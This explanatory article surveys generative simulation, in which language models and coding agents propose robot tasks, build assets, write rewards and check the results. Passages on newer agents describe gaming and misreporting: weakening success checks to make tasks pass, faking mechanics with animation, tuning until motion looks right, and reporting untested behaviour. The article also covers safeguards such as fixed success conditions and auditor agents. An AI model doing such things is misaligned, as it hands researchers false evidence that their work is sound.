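# Generative simulation pipelines: from language-model task proposals to robot training and test environments

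## What is a generated robot environment, and why were pipelines built to make them?

A generated robot environment is a simulated place and a task for a robot to do there, both produced by a mostly automatic pipeline instead of a human designer. The place might be a tabletop with coloured blocks or a furnished flat, and the task might be to stack the blocks or find the bed. Language models supply most of the ideas and much of the code, other generative models supply some of the objects, and a physics simulator makes the result behave roughly as it would in the real world. This method is usually called generative simulation. Research groups began publishing such pipelines in 2023, mainly to give robots more, and more varied, experience to learn from.

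### Policies, rollouts and simulators

The policy is the program that learns. At each moment, it receives what the robot can observe and returns what the robot should do next. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write this as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$ in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The observation $o_t$ combines the camera images, the written instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is usually a short sequence of future actions rather than a single one, which limits the build-up of small errors.

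A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a large model that has learned from web data to link images and text. Engineers train that model further on robot data until it outputs actions. The term dates from *RT-2* (2023), a paper on a Google DeepMind system that represents robot actions as text tokens, the units a language model writes in. Most recent models of this kind have 3 to 7 billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's count.

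A policy works in a loop. Its action moves the arm, which changes what the cameras show, and the policy chooses its next action from the new images. A rollout is one run of this loop from the starting state of a task to its end. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish execution from training. During execution, new observations change the policy's next action but not its parameters. During training, an algorithm uses records of past rollouts to change the parameters.

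A physics simulator can replace the real world in the loop. It uses the positions, shapes, masses and joints of everything in the scene, and the forces the robot applies, to compute where everything will be a fraction of a second later. It renders the images that the robot's cameras would capture, and it holds exact values that no camera could provide, such as the angle of every hinge. Training in simulation is also fast. In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) trained one navigation policy for 423 million steps in about five days. A single physical robot taking one step a second would need more than thirteen years to take that many.

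### The parts of a simulated task

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) contains 100 hand-built tasks for a robot arm mounted on a table. One of the simplest, taking the lid off a saucepan, shows what a designer has to supply. A scene file contains the pan, the lid, a proximity sensor, and a series of waypoints for the arm. A second file, about twenty lines of Python, contains the instruction ("take lid off the saucepan") and the success check, which is true only when the gripper holds the lid and the sensor detects it. The simulator moves the whole arrangement to a new position at the start of each rollout. For training, the benchmark gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before that. It also provides unlimited demonstrations, which a motion planner produces by steering the arm through the waypoints.

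What counts as one task is partly subjective. "Pick up the apple" and "pick up the banana" could be two tasks or one. James and colleagues treat them as variations of a single task, and reserve "episode" for a run in which only the positions change. Others divide tasks differently, so task counts from different benchmarks are only roughly comparable.

The pan and the lid are assets, 3D models with the shape, and often the mass and joints, that a simulator needs. Several pipelines describe their assets in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF). The developers of the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robot software, introduced URDF in 2009 to describe a robot independently of any one program. Tola and Corke (2023), in *Understanding URDF*, found that 11 of 12 common simulation tools accept it. A URDF file is an XML file that describes an object as links and joints. Each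 link is a rigid body with a mass, a visual shape for rendering and a collision shape, often a simpler one, for calculating contacts. Each joint connects a parent link to a child link and determines how the child can move. A revolute joint lets it turn within limits, a prismatic joint lets it slide, and a fixed joint prevents it from moving relative to the parent. Because every link is rigid, URDF cannot describe cloth or dough.

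*Gen2Sim* (Katara, Xian and Fragkiadaki, 2023) gives the example of a microwave oven with a body, a door and a handle. A revolute joint with a range from 0 to 1 lets the door swing, and a fixed joint attaches the handle to the door. Without the joint information, the model would still look like a microwave, but a robot couldn't open the door.

The joint information also makes it possible to write a reward. For the door-opening task, Katara and colleagues set the reward to the door's joint value minus the distance between the gripper and the handle. This reward rises as the gripper approaches the handle and as the door opens, so a policy that has never opened the door still gets some guidance, unlike with RLBench's reward of a single point on completion. The same code checks for success by comparing the door's position with the upper limit of its joint.

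Reinforcement learning uses this kind of reward function to improve the policy by trial and error. After each step, the function returns a number $r_t$. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total over a rollout, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$, where the discount $\gamma$, usually just under 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations instead. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the algorithm adjusts the policy until it reproduces the actions an expert took in recorded examples. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, points out that this removes the need to design a reward and reduces the risks of exploration. However, a person or a program has to produce the examples first.

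### Why hand-building was the bottleneck

Researchers turned to simulation because real robots gather experience slowly. In *Towards Generalist Robots*, Xian, Gervet and colleagues (2023) cite RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, whose builders spent 17 months collecting demonstrations with 13 robots. Kadam and Parsa put the total at about 130,000 episodes, which works out to about twenty per robot per day.

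Simulation removed this burden but added another, because people had to build the environments the robot would practise in. According to Katara and colleagues, this means designing each asset's appearance and physics, arranging the scene, defining the task, and then writing a reward function or programming a set of demonstrations. Professional 3D artists spent about 320 hours building ten houses that Deitke and colleagues commissioned for evaluating navigation policies, and that work did not include creating any new tasks to do in them.

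Collections therefore stayed small. *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical hand-made benchmark at "tens to hundreds of tasks". *RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 tasks in ManiSkill2, 50 in Meta-World, 100 in BEHAVIOR-100 and 106 in RLBench, which had grown slightly since 2019. BEHAVIOR-1K was an exception, with 1,000 everyday activities. Scenes were also scarce. Among interactive simulators, Deitke and colleagues counted 15 scenes in iGibson, 89 in RoboTHOR and 120 in AI2-iTHOR. A set of 1,000 scanned buildings existed, but a robot could only move through them, because it could not pick up or open anything inside.

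Policies overfit to small collections of environments, doing well in the rooms they trained in and poorly elsewhere. To address this, Deitke and colleagues built ProcTHOR, a program that generates houses using rules. It starts from a specification such as "one bedroom, one bathroom, one kitchen, one living room", generates a matching floor plan, and fills the rooms from a library of 1,633 assets. It produced 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation. Training on these houses raised the success rate at finding a named object in the artist-built houses from 18.5% to 31.4%, which is fair evidence that the shortage of environments had been limiting policies' performance.

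The rules also had limits. People had to specify that a refrigerator stands along a wall and that a dining table comes with four chairs, and the probability of a given object appearing on a kitchen counter came from counts in older, hand-modelled rooms. *Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) slightly understates ProcTHOR's range by describing it as confined to four types of room. Deitke and colleagues also show classrooms, libraries and offices, but a person had to write a further specification for each.

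More houses also do not mean more kinds of task. In all 10,000 houses, the policies practised the same few: finding an object, carrying an object to a given point, and putting a disturbed room back in order. Rule-based systems for robot arms were similarly limited. According to the RoboGen paper, those that combined rules with automatic planners stayed within relatively simple pick-and-place tasks. In the GenSim paper, Wang and colleagues say that existing methods could produce diverse scenes but not diverse tasks, because a person had to think up and verify each new task. Both papers may overstate the shortage, since each introduces a remedy for it, but the published counts support their claim.

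### The common sequence

Xian and colleagues proposed the alternative in a May 2023 position paper and called it generative simulation. They argued that language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what kitchens contain and what people do in them, but learn almost nothing about the forces needed to sweep a floor. The models should therefore propose the tasks, scenes and rewards, and the robot should learn the physical skill by practising in a simulator. The argument depends on whether a model's general knowledge of kitchens is good enough to produce a kitchen that a simulator can use. The paper presented conversations with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but included no trained robot.

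Those conversations show most of the sequence that later pipelines follow, though the order varies and some pipelines skip stages. The first stage is the task proposal. Given the goal of cleaning a kitchen, GPT-4 suggested chores including sweeping the floor, which it broke into steps such as grasping the broom handle. The next stage is collecting the assets. GPT-4 named nine objects likely to be in the room, including the broom and the refrigerator, and a pipeline would then fetch matching 3D models from a database or generate them.

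The third stage is placement, where the example is less convincing than the surrounding text. In a kitchen four metres square, GPT-4 put a broom "leaning against the wall" half a metre from the nearest wall, and a dustpan "hanging on the wall" at a height of zero. Xian and colleagues anticipated such errors and suggested rendering the scene and asking a model whether it looked plausible.

In the fourth stage, the model writes code. GPT-4 turned its list of coordinates into simulator commands and wrote a reward for grasping the broom. The reward is 1 if the gripper is within a centimetre of the broom and the broom lies between its fingers. Otherwise, it is a penalty that grows with distance.

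The pipeline then checks the generated task or scene, a step that simulation pipelines included before they used language models. RLBench came with a tool that attempts several demonstrations of each new task to confirm that the planner rarely fails, and ProcTHOR discards any house in which a simulated robot cannot reach every room. After the check, either a scripted expert or planner solves the task to produce demonstrations, or reinforcement learning trains a policy on the reward. Finally, the pipeline saves the task in a library or discards it.

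The four pipelines that appear most often in the following sections give the language model different shares of this work:

- In GenSim, Wang and colleagues have it write both the task proposal and the complete task code, from which scripted demonstrations for imitation learning follow, and then help decide whether the task enters the library.
- In Gen2Sim, Katara and colleagues leave the shapes of new objects to image-based models and use the language model for sizes and masses, for tasks that suit the assets already in the scene, and for the rewards that drive reinforcement learning.
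- In RoboGen, Wang and colleagues extend its role to nearly every stage, from the proposal and the layout to the choice of a learning method for each part of the task.
- In Holodeck, Yang and colleagues let it choose the floor plan, the objects and relations such as "coffee table, in front of, sofa", while a solver works out the exact positions and the robot's task comes from elsewhere.

Simulated data is now used to train some of the largest policies. Kadam and Parsa report that the training data included 780,000 simulated trajectories (each the record of one rollout) for NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and 7.2 million for Alibaba's Qwen-VLA.

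A training environment provides experience that updates a policy's parameters, while a test environment is used to evaluate a policy with its parameters fixed. *ReGen* (2025), a later paper on generative simulation, observes that these two uses of simulation have had largely separate research communities. All four of these pipelines came from the training community.

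## How does a language model write a complete manipulation task?

In GenSim, Wang and colleagues define a task as a Python program and its instruction template, so all the arrangements of objects that one program can produce count as a single task. GPT-4 wrote the programs in 2023, working from text alone. The tasks all use a robot arm with a suction gripper that stands over a table and can only push objects or pick them up and put them down. A start pose and an end pose for the gripper fully describe each action, so the model has to work out what should go where but not how the arm should move.

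### From seed tasks to code

GenSim's task library started with ten human-written tasks from CLIPort, an earlier system for language-guided pick-and-place. GenSim adds to it in two modes. In exploratory mode, GPT-4 can propose any new task that differs enough from the existing ones. In goal-directed mode, a user names a target task, such as building a rainbow-coloured pyramid, and the model either writes that task or proposes simpler ones that could prepare a policy for it.

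The model writes a description of the task first and then the code. The prompt for the description contains the available assets, a few good tasks from the library, the names of earlier proposals, and some bad tasks with the reasons for rejecting them. Its rules require the task to be physically feasible and the description to specify the number, shape and colour of the objects. Another rule is "Tasks that have more colors and shapes are interesting." The model returns a name, a one-sentence description and a list of asset files, which do not always agree. For a task called build-car, the description was of a simple car made of blocks and cylinders, but the asset list contained a block and a ball.

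Before writing the code, the model picks four programs from the library as references, and their text is added to the prompt. For a task about building a colour-coordinated arch, it chose an existing arch task, two block-stacking tasks and an insertion task. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, helps because the simulator's interface has conventions that a model is unlikely to guess. For instance, some asset files are templates that need an extra function call before the simulator can load them. Fewer of the generated programs worked when Wang and colleagues asked for the description and the code in a single prompt, or left out most of the reference programs.

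They also kept an "error book" of GPT-4's typical mistakes, such as naming asset files that did not exist, making objects too large to stack, and writing fewer instructions than there were movements. A longer version of the pipeline had GPT-4 review these errors before writing code. This version produced more stable code for difficult tasks but cost more to run.

### One program, from top to bottom

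One of the generated tasks, color-ordered-insertion, asks the robot to put L-shaped blocks into fixtures of the same colour in a set order. Wang and colleagues describe it as combining two seed tasks, one about inserting a block into a fixture and one about putting blocks into coloured bowls. Nearly all of the task's program is a single function, `reset`, which the simulator calls at the start of each rollout.

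The function begins with a list of four colours: red, blue, green and yellow. For each colour, it places an immovable fixture, 12 centimetres square and 2 centimetres high, at a random position on the table. A second loop places four L-shaped blocks in the same way. Every rollout has the same objects in different positions.

A third loop creates one goal per block. The target is the pose of the fixture of the same colour, and the success check compares the block's pose with it, including orientation. Each goal contributes a quarter of the total reward and has its own instruction, such as "put the red L shape block in the L shape hole". A few dozen lines of code produce the scene, the success check and the instructions.

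The task has two small flaws. The code builds a dictionary called `color_order` but never uses it, so the "specific order" is just the order in which the loop adds the goals. The more important flaw is that the instruction doesn't specify which of the four L-shaped holes on the table to use, although the goal accepts only the hole in the fixture that matches the block. This does little harm in training, because the demonstrations always show the matching fixture, and a policy trained on 200 of them succeeded 93% of the time. But a policy that had never seen those demonstrations could follow the instruction exactly and still fail.

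### The expert, the critic and the library

Next, the pipeline runs the program. For each goal in turn, a scripted expert picks up the object and puts it down at the target pose. If the expert achieves every goal and collects the full reward, the program can produce demonstrations.

The pipeline then sends the description and code back to GPT-4, along with a list of the tasks already in the library, and prompts it to judge whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code does what the description says. The pipeline runs this check three times in parallel, with some randomness in the answers, and accepts the task only if the answers agree.

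The critic can catch errors that running the code would not reveal. In one proposal, the robot had to remove L-shaped blocks from their fixtures and reinsert them in a set colour order from left to right. In one answer, the critic rejected the task as a near copy of color-ordered-insertion. In another, it judged the idea worthwhile but pointed out that the code placed the fixtures at random, so nothing ensured the left-to-right order.

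Accepted programs join the library, where they serve as references for later tasks. They can also be used to train cheaper models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several on about a hundred of GPT-4's programs and tested them on ten held-out tasks, with three attempts at each. GPT-4 still performed best. Code Llama, an open model from Meta, produced nothing sensible from prompts alone but came close to GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning.

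The library drifts because its existing tasks serve as examples for new ones. Colour-matching tasks multiplied, while tasks with ropes or piles of small objects stayed rare. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the library's influence on new proposals, though the rule that more colours are interesting probably contributed. The pipeline produced 120 tasks, but some differ only in name. At least three amount to putting coloured objects into matching bowls.

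### Three nested pass rates

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of generated code with three pass rates. A program is *syntax-correct* if it parses and the model's answer has the required format. It is *runtime-verified* if it also runs without errors, which rules out problems such as missing asset files. It counts as *task completed* if the scripted expert also achieves every goal. Each test includes the one before it. If $S$, $R$ and $C$ are the sets of programs that pass the first, second and third tests out of $N$ generated, then

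$$C \subseteq R \subseteq S, \qquad \frac{|C|}{N} \le \frac{|R|}{N} \le \frac{|S|}{N}.$$

None of the three involves the instruction. The expert gets its targets from the same goals that determine the reward, so if those goals are wrong, the expert performs the wrong task and still passes the check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give the example of a task about placing coloured cylinders on stands. The instructions are commands like "place the red cylinder on the red stand", but the code has the robot stack as many cylinders as possible on one block.

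A program printed as a sample of generated code has a similar fault. Its instruction is to build a pyramid in each of four zones, with red, blue, green and yellow blocks in that order from bottom to top. The code lists six positions for a pyramid, three at the bottom, two above them and one on top, but uses only the first four. The red, blue and green blocks therefore end up side by side on the bottom level, with the yellow one above. In the comparison of models, a fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote a task that specifies the red container, but its code places three containers, none of them red, and accepts a cylinder in any of the three.

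The pass rates also don't account for duplicate tasks, and they count a task as a failure when the expert isn't good enough to do it. This matters more when the tasks are used for testing than for training.

People make the last check. Three users with different amounts of simulation experience each reviewed 30 generated tasks, mostly by watching a video and deciding whether the robot's actions matched the instruction. They took an average of 12.8, 5.1 and 17.4 seconds per task. The mean is just under 12 seconds, slightly more than the "less than 10 seconds" reported in the paper's text. Checking is therefore quick, but the results are hard to interpret because the users passed 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues call these judgments subjective. Even the most lenient user rejected one task in five, although in normal use people review only tasks that the expert has completed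 and the critic has approved.

### Does training on the generated tasks help?

Flawed tasks can still be useful as training data. Policies trained on a single task averaged 75.8% success on GPT-4's tasks and 76.6% on human-written ones. Adding generated tasks to the training data raised performance on the original CLIPort tasks by more than 50% when each of those had only a handful of demonstrations. After training on enough generated tasks, a policy could do some tasks it had never practised about 40% of the time.

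Wang and colleagues also ran a more demanding test on a real robot. They pretrained policies in simulation on different sets of tasks, then fine-tuned each one on 205 real demonstrations, between 10 and 25 for each of twelve tasks. An xArm-7 robot arm with a suction gripper attempted every task ten times. The policy pretrained on 70 generated tasks succeeded in 62.5% of attempts. The rate was 46.7% with 50 generated tasks, 39.2% with only the human-written tasks, and 27.5% with no pretraining. A policy that was not fine-tuned on real data failed every time.

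The result for 70 tasks is fairly convincing. The 70-task policy matched or beat the policy pretrained on human-written tasks in all twelve comparisons, and did much better in several. The evidence that 50 generated tasks are better than the human-written ones is weaker, since the 50-task policy had only nine more successes in 120 attempts and scored lower on four of the twelve tasks. The experiment supports the claim that more tasks help and that GPT-4 can supply them cheaply. But because it had no policy pretrained on 70 human-written tasks, it doesn't show whether a generated task is as useful as a human-written one.

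### GenSim2: objects with joints

To open a safe, a robot must follow the arc of its door, which a start pose and an end pose cannot describe. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a team that overlapped with GenSim's, covers such tasks. Its objects include laptops, drawers, ovens and boxes with lids, in more than 200 versions. The team left only one joint free on each object to make it easier for the model to handle. The pipeline produced 100 tasks, half with a single step and half with several, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it again.

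Writing the task code works much as it did in GenSim. The new part is solving the task, because no simple expert can open every kind of door. GenSim2 mainly uses kPAM, a planner that works with keypoints, which are labelled points on an object. For a box with a lid, the process runs as follows:

1. A person marks one to three keypoints on the box, which takes about eight seconds.
2. The pipeline runs the task code, renders the scene, and gives the image and the keypoints to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.
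3. The model writes constraints on how the gripper must touch the lid, and kPAM solves an optimisation problem to find a gripper pose that satisfies them.
4. The model writes the movements that lead up to this pose and follow from it, and the planner turns the whole sequence into a trajectory.

Because the constraints refer to points on the object, the same solution still works when the box moves or is swapped for another. For tasks that involve thin objects or complicated contact, the pipeline can instead use reinforcement learning with a reward that the language model writes.

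Giving the model images helped considerably, since it often got the constraints wrong without them. Asking for the constraints first and then the movements raised the success rate by over 30% compared with asking for both at once. GPT-4V was less useful as a judge, and sometimes gave irrelevant answers when asked whether a proposed solution would work.

To create tasks with several steps, Hua and colleagues had the model either invent a long task and break it down or combine existing single-step tasks. They tried the first approach with both GPT-4 and o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and also ran RoboGen for comparison.

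| Tasks and method | Ran without errors | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, GenSim2 | 94% | 78% |
| Single-step, RoboGen | 94% | 58% |
| Multi-step, GenSim2, combining existing tasks | 100% | 68% |
| Multi-step, GenSim2, broken down by o1 | 87% | 60% |
| Multi-step, GenSim2, broken down by GPT-4 | 83% | 54% |
| Multi-step, RoboGen | 76% | 43% |

The two systems' single-step code ran equally often, so the difference between them comes from how they solve the tasks. RoboGen depends on reinforcement learning with a generated reward, which Hua and colleagues consider more fragile than a planner. The "solved" column therefore measures the task and the solver together, and a task that RoboGen failed to solve may still have been sound. A seven-step breakfast task was also too complex for GenSim2's planner, so a person controlled the robot instead.

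Hua and colleagues then trained one policy to do eight real tasks, such as closing a laptop and opening a safe, and tested it ten times on each. With ten real demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 36.3% of attempts. With 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones, it succeeded in 42.5%, and with both, 57.5%. The gain was uneven across tasks, as the policy trained on both kinds of data never opened the box, while the simulation-only policy opened it half the time.

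GenSim2 reduced the human effort needed to create tasks in a test where three users created five tasks each, with and without it. With GenSim2, an expert took 159 seconds per task instead of 464, one newcomer took 241 instead of 779, and another took 292 instead of 727. Users spent over 90% of their time with GenSim2 waiting for the language model.

### How well do newer models do?

GPT-4 and o1 are now old models. Today's pipelines use coding agents, which are language models that can run their own code, check the result and revise the code. GenSim's model arranged known objects for a known robot skill, but a current agent may also have to build the scene, choose the physics and program the robot.

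*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for the physical world, separates three questions about a generated environment: whether it runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it means what the designer intended. The third is the hardest to check, and GenSim's pass rates measure only the first two. Some later systems, such as GRS, have the model write tests along with the task.

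Language models now commonly write task code that runs, though not always. *AnyTask* (2025) describes a framework in which the model writes a task's success check first and then its reset function, reward and scripted policy. Li and colleagues report that the reset, state and success-check code ran without errors for 64% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. Policies trained on the resulting data, without any real demonstrations, succeeded in 44% of attempts at eight real tasks.

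The best recent measurement comes from *Video2World* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which gave nine coding agents one attempt at each of 222 problems. For each problem, the agent received a video of a person or a robot doing a task and had to rebuild the task in a simulator, including a program for the simulated robot. The evaluators ran each submission themselves and compared the result with task requirements that the agent had never seen. They also required every change after the start to come from the simulated physics, so an agent could not pass by setting the object's position to the goal directly.

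All nine agents produced something that ran in 88% to 93% of cases, but success at the task varied far more. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 25.5% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 16.0% and GPT-6 Astra 10.7%, while the other six stayed below 5%. A reference version, which people helped to build with extra information about the source, reached 58.8%. These figures are not comparable with GenSim2's, because rebuilding an arbitrary scene from video is much harder than writing a task for a fixed set of assets, and because a failure may lie in the robot program rather than the simulated world. They do show that an output's ability to run is weak evidence that the task can be completed. Appearance is also a poor guide to task success. GPT-6 Astra reproduced the shapes of objects more accurately than Fable 5.1, with an average error of 0.69 centimetres against 1.00, but completed fewer than half as many tasks.

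Much of the recent progress depends on giving the agent feedback from running its code. In *EmbodiedSmith*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had an agent turn 16 task prompts into scenes, success conditions and sequences of robot skills, with ten separate attempts per task. The resulting demonstrations succeeded 67% of the time on average. When the agent could not revise its plan after a failed run, success dropped to 4% on short tasks for a fixed arm and to zero in the other three categories. Other systems gain less from feedback. Li and colleagues report that it raised success from 62.1% to 71.3% in RoboTwin 2.0, which generates programs that act as the scripted expert.

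An agent that can edit everything while repairing a task could make the task pass by weakening its success check. Qin and colleagues prevent this by keeping the success conditions fixed while the agent revises the robot's position, grasps and movements. The conditions could still be wrong from the start, so the researchers add a review by a separate vision-language model.

The physics can be wrong as well. *HARBOR* (2026) describes an agent that writes the task, reward and training code for four simulators. The agent managed with three, but in the fourth, MJLab, it struggled to find physical parameters that kept the robot stable, even though it could set up the task and write a reward.

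Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, list what goes wrong when someone just asks a strong coding agent for a simulation. The agent may replace missing mechanics with an animation, adjust parameters until the motion looks right, or report behaviour that it never tested. A picture won't reveal these faults, because an object can appear in the image and have no physical effect. To catch them, one agent builds the simulation and four others audit it, over three rounds. The auditors read the code and repeat the builder's experiments, and one of them tries to break the simulation using only actions the robot is allowed to take. Li and colleagues report that this auditor found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. The builder and the auditors were all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, so they may have overlooked some of the same things.

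Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSimStudio*, followed one generated task through to a real robot. RoboSimStudio is a toolkit in which a person or a coding agent can change a simulation's materials, contact model and physics solver and immediately see the effect. In the task, one robot arm holds a bar while another wipes a marker stripe off it with a sponge. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each built a simulation from a smartphone video in about an hour, without calibrated cameras or ready-made models of the scene. One of them had a verified wipe after 56 minutes. The agents received a text record of each run, including when the sponge touched the bar and how far the gripper was from its target, which helped them find errors in the robot's geometry and in the contact between sponge and bar.

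Chen and colleagues used the simulation to improve a policy written as an editable program. Over 14 rounds of revision, the share of the stripe that the policy wiped in simulation rose from 0% to 100%, and the policy then completed the task on the real robot. In one real rollout, however, the sponge pushed the bar's support out of place and lost contact. In the simulation, the agent had fixed the support to the table, so this failure could not occur. Given a video and a description of the failure, the agent made the support a free object, and the revised simulation reproduced the slipping and tipping.

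This was a pilot on a single task, and Chen and colleagues judged the match with reality mostly by eye. The agents also relied on robot and material models already in the toolkit. People used the toolkit to build the paper's 18 other simulations, including ones of cables, cloth and a USB plug. Still, the fixed support is a useful example of an error that no check inside the simulation would have caught, because the program ran, the task was solvable, and wiping the stripe was what the designers intended.

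## How do RoboGen and Gen2Sim supply objects, physics and rewards?

GenSim limited the language model to a fixed set of objects and relied on a scripted expert to move them. Gen2Sim and RoboGen add new objects, give them physical properties, and write rewards so that a robot can learn movements nobody has scripted, such as pulling a door open. This allows many more kinds of task but also introduces more possible errors. An object can have the wrong weight or lack a joint that the task depends on, and a reward can encourage the wrong behaviour.

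### From a picture to a solid shape

Gen2Sim builds each new object from a picture. The picture can be a photo of the robot's surroundings, a web search result for a word such as "avocado", or the output of an image generator. GPT-4 lists objects worth building. Katara and colleagues then turn each picture into a mesh (a surface made of small flat polygons) that a simulator can load.

A single picture shows only one side of an object, so the rest has to come from general knowledge of what objects look like. Gen2Sim gets this knowledge from a diffusion model. Researchers build such a model by adding random noise to images and training a neural network to predict the noise. A network that does this well can also remove noise, so it has in effect learned what plausible images look like. Gen2Sim's model, Zero-1-to-3, was trained on pairs of views of the same object. Given one view and a camera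 rotation, it generates an image of how the object might look from the new angle.

Generating a dozen such views separately would give a dozen pictures that might not fit together. Score distillation avoids this by adjusting a single 3D shape until it looks right from every angle. Each round has five steps:

1. The program renders the current shape from a random camera position.
2. It adds a known pattern of noise to the render.
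3. The diffusion model predicts the noise, using the original picture and the camera position as a guide.
4. The program subtracts the true noise from the prediction.
5. It changes the shape slightly to reduce the difference, and starts again.

If the render is already a plausible view of the object, the prediction is accurate and the differences average out to almost nothing. If the back of an avocado is flat where it should bulge, the model treats part of the flaw as noise, and the difference shows which pixels are wrong and in which direction. Katara and colleagues write the resulting gradient as

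$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(a_t I + \sigma_t \epsilon;\, t, c) - \epsilon\big)\, \frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta} \,\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers that describe the 3D shape, $I$ is the render, $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\epsilon_\phi$ is the model's prediction of it. The guide $c$ combines the original picture with the camera rotation, $t$ is the noise level, which sets $a_t$ and $\sigma_t$, and $w(t)$ weights the levels. The expression in the inner brackets is a correction to the render. The last factor, $\partial I/\partial\theta$, is how much each pixel changes with a small change in the shape, so multiplying by it turns that correction into one for the object. The diffusion model does not change. For the original camera position, a separate term compares the render with the picture directly, which keeps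 the visible side faithful.

The fitting has two stages. The first uses a neural radiance field, a network that stores colour and density at points in space. The second converts this field into a mesh and refines it. Another model, TEXTure, can then repaint the mesh with other plausible surfaces, which gives the robot more varied objects to train on.

Katara and colleagues judged their shapes to be more accurate than those from RealFusion and Make-It-3D, two earlier methods that guide the diffusion model with text. They based this on renders from four angles and did not measure the error. The side hidden in the photo is also a guess, so if a photo of a mug doesn't show the handle, the mesh could look convincing and have no handle.

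### Size, mass and friction

A mesh made from a picture has no scale, since a photo of a toy car can look much like a photo of a real one. Gen2Sim therefore prompts GPT-4 for a plausible range of widths, heights, depths and masses for each category of object, and scales the mesh to fit. MeshLab, a mesh-processing program, calculates the inertia matrix from the mass and shape. This matrix determines how strongly the object resists rotation about each axis. Gen2Sim puts the results in a URDF file.

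Katara and colleagues list the ranges for eight kinds of fruit and vegetable and call them reasonable. As a rough check, the last column below shows the density that the ranges imply for five of them, using the middle of each range and treating the object as an ellipsoid. For comparison, water has a density of 1.

| Object | Mass (g) | Length × width × height (cm) | Implied density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
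| Raspberry | 3–5 | 2–3 × 2–3 × 2–3 | 0.5 |
| Avocado | 150–250 | 10–12 × 6–8 × 4–5 | 1.1 |
| Coconut | 600–800 | 10–15 × 8–12 × 8–12 | 1.1 |
| Corn | 50–100 | 10–15 × 8–12 × 8–12 | 0.1 |
| Watermelon | 5,000–7,000 | 30–40 × 20–30 × 20–30 | 0.5 |

The avocado and coconut have believable sizes and masses. The corn has the same dimensions as the coconut but about a tenth of its mass, which makes it roughly as dense as cork. The watermelon is about half as dense as it should be. Most of the individual numbers look plausible at a glance, and the errors appear only when size and mass are compared. A robot could lift this corn with far less force than a real ear of that size would need, and a light knock would send it rolling.

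Gen2Sim's prompts cover size and mass but not friction, which determines whether an object slips from the gripper. In *Seed3D 1.0* (2025), a paper on a model that turns images into 3D objects, a vision-language model estimates scale, but the simulator applies the same default friction to every object. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model estimates ranges for scale, mass and friction from renders taken at several angles. Its developers also repair the geometry, because meshes from image-to-3D models can have holes or edges where surfaces join in impossible ways. Estimating mass from appearance can still fail, because a full milk carton looks the same as an empty one.

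### Objects with moving parts

Gen2Sim's version of score distillation can produce only rigid objects. A microwave made this way would be a solid block with a picture of a door on its front. For objects with joints, Katara and colleagues used PartNet-Mobility and GAPartNet, two collections whose moving parts people had already modelled and labelled.

Newer models can generate the joints too. *PhysX-Anything* (2025) presents a model that turns a single photo into an object with moving parts, physical properties and a URDF file. The paper also introduces a training set of more than 2,000 common objects with physical annotations. *PhysX-Omni* (2026) extends the approach to soft objects.

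These models are still less dependable than a good library. *AffordCraft* (2026) describes a system that finds the object in a photo and the part the robot must operate, picks the best match from a library of jointed models, and fits it to the photo without altering the model's parts or joints. It produced a physically valid asset for 1,713 (86%) of 2,000 photos from 31 categories. Five generative methods reached at most 47% on the same photos and needed 6 to 97 times as much computing time per valid asset.

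Physical validity doesn't guarantee that an asset suits the task, though. AffordCraft's assets were ready for the instructed task in only 53.5% of the photos labelled for task readiness. A library also limits what a pipeline can represent, since the closest available microwave may have its handle in a different place from the one in the photo. Such differences may add useful variety for training, but they matter more when the goal is to reproduce a particular kitchen.

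### The microwave-door reward

Once the objects are in the scene, Gen2Sim prompts GPT-4 to propose tasks, divide them into subtasks and write a reward function for each. A script reads the URDF files and lists every part, joint and joint limit in the prompt. The prompt also lists four functions that the reward functions may call. These return a part's position, the gripper's position, a joint's current state and a joint's limits.

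The rest of the prompt is one worked example, a scene with a microwave and a cup. It lists five tasks: opening the door, closing it, picking up the cup, placing the cup, and putting the cup in the microwave. The last has three subtasks: opening the microwave, picking up the cup, and placing it inside. *Scaling up Robot Skill Learning with Generative Simulation* (Katara, 2024), a master's thesis on the same system, gives the full code for the door-opening reward described earlier. This code is part of the prompt, so it shows the pattern GPT-4 was meant to follow and is not evidence of how well GPT-4 writes rewards.

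Let $p_g$ be the position of the gripper, $p_h$ the position of the door handle, and $q$ the state of the door's joint, which runs from 0 when closed to $q_{\max} = 1$ when open. The code computes

$$r = q - \lVert p_g - p_h \rVert, \qquad \text{success if } |q - q_{\max}| < 0.1.$$

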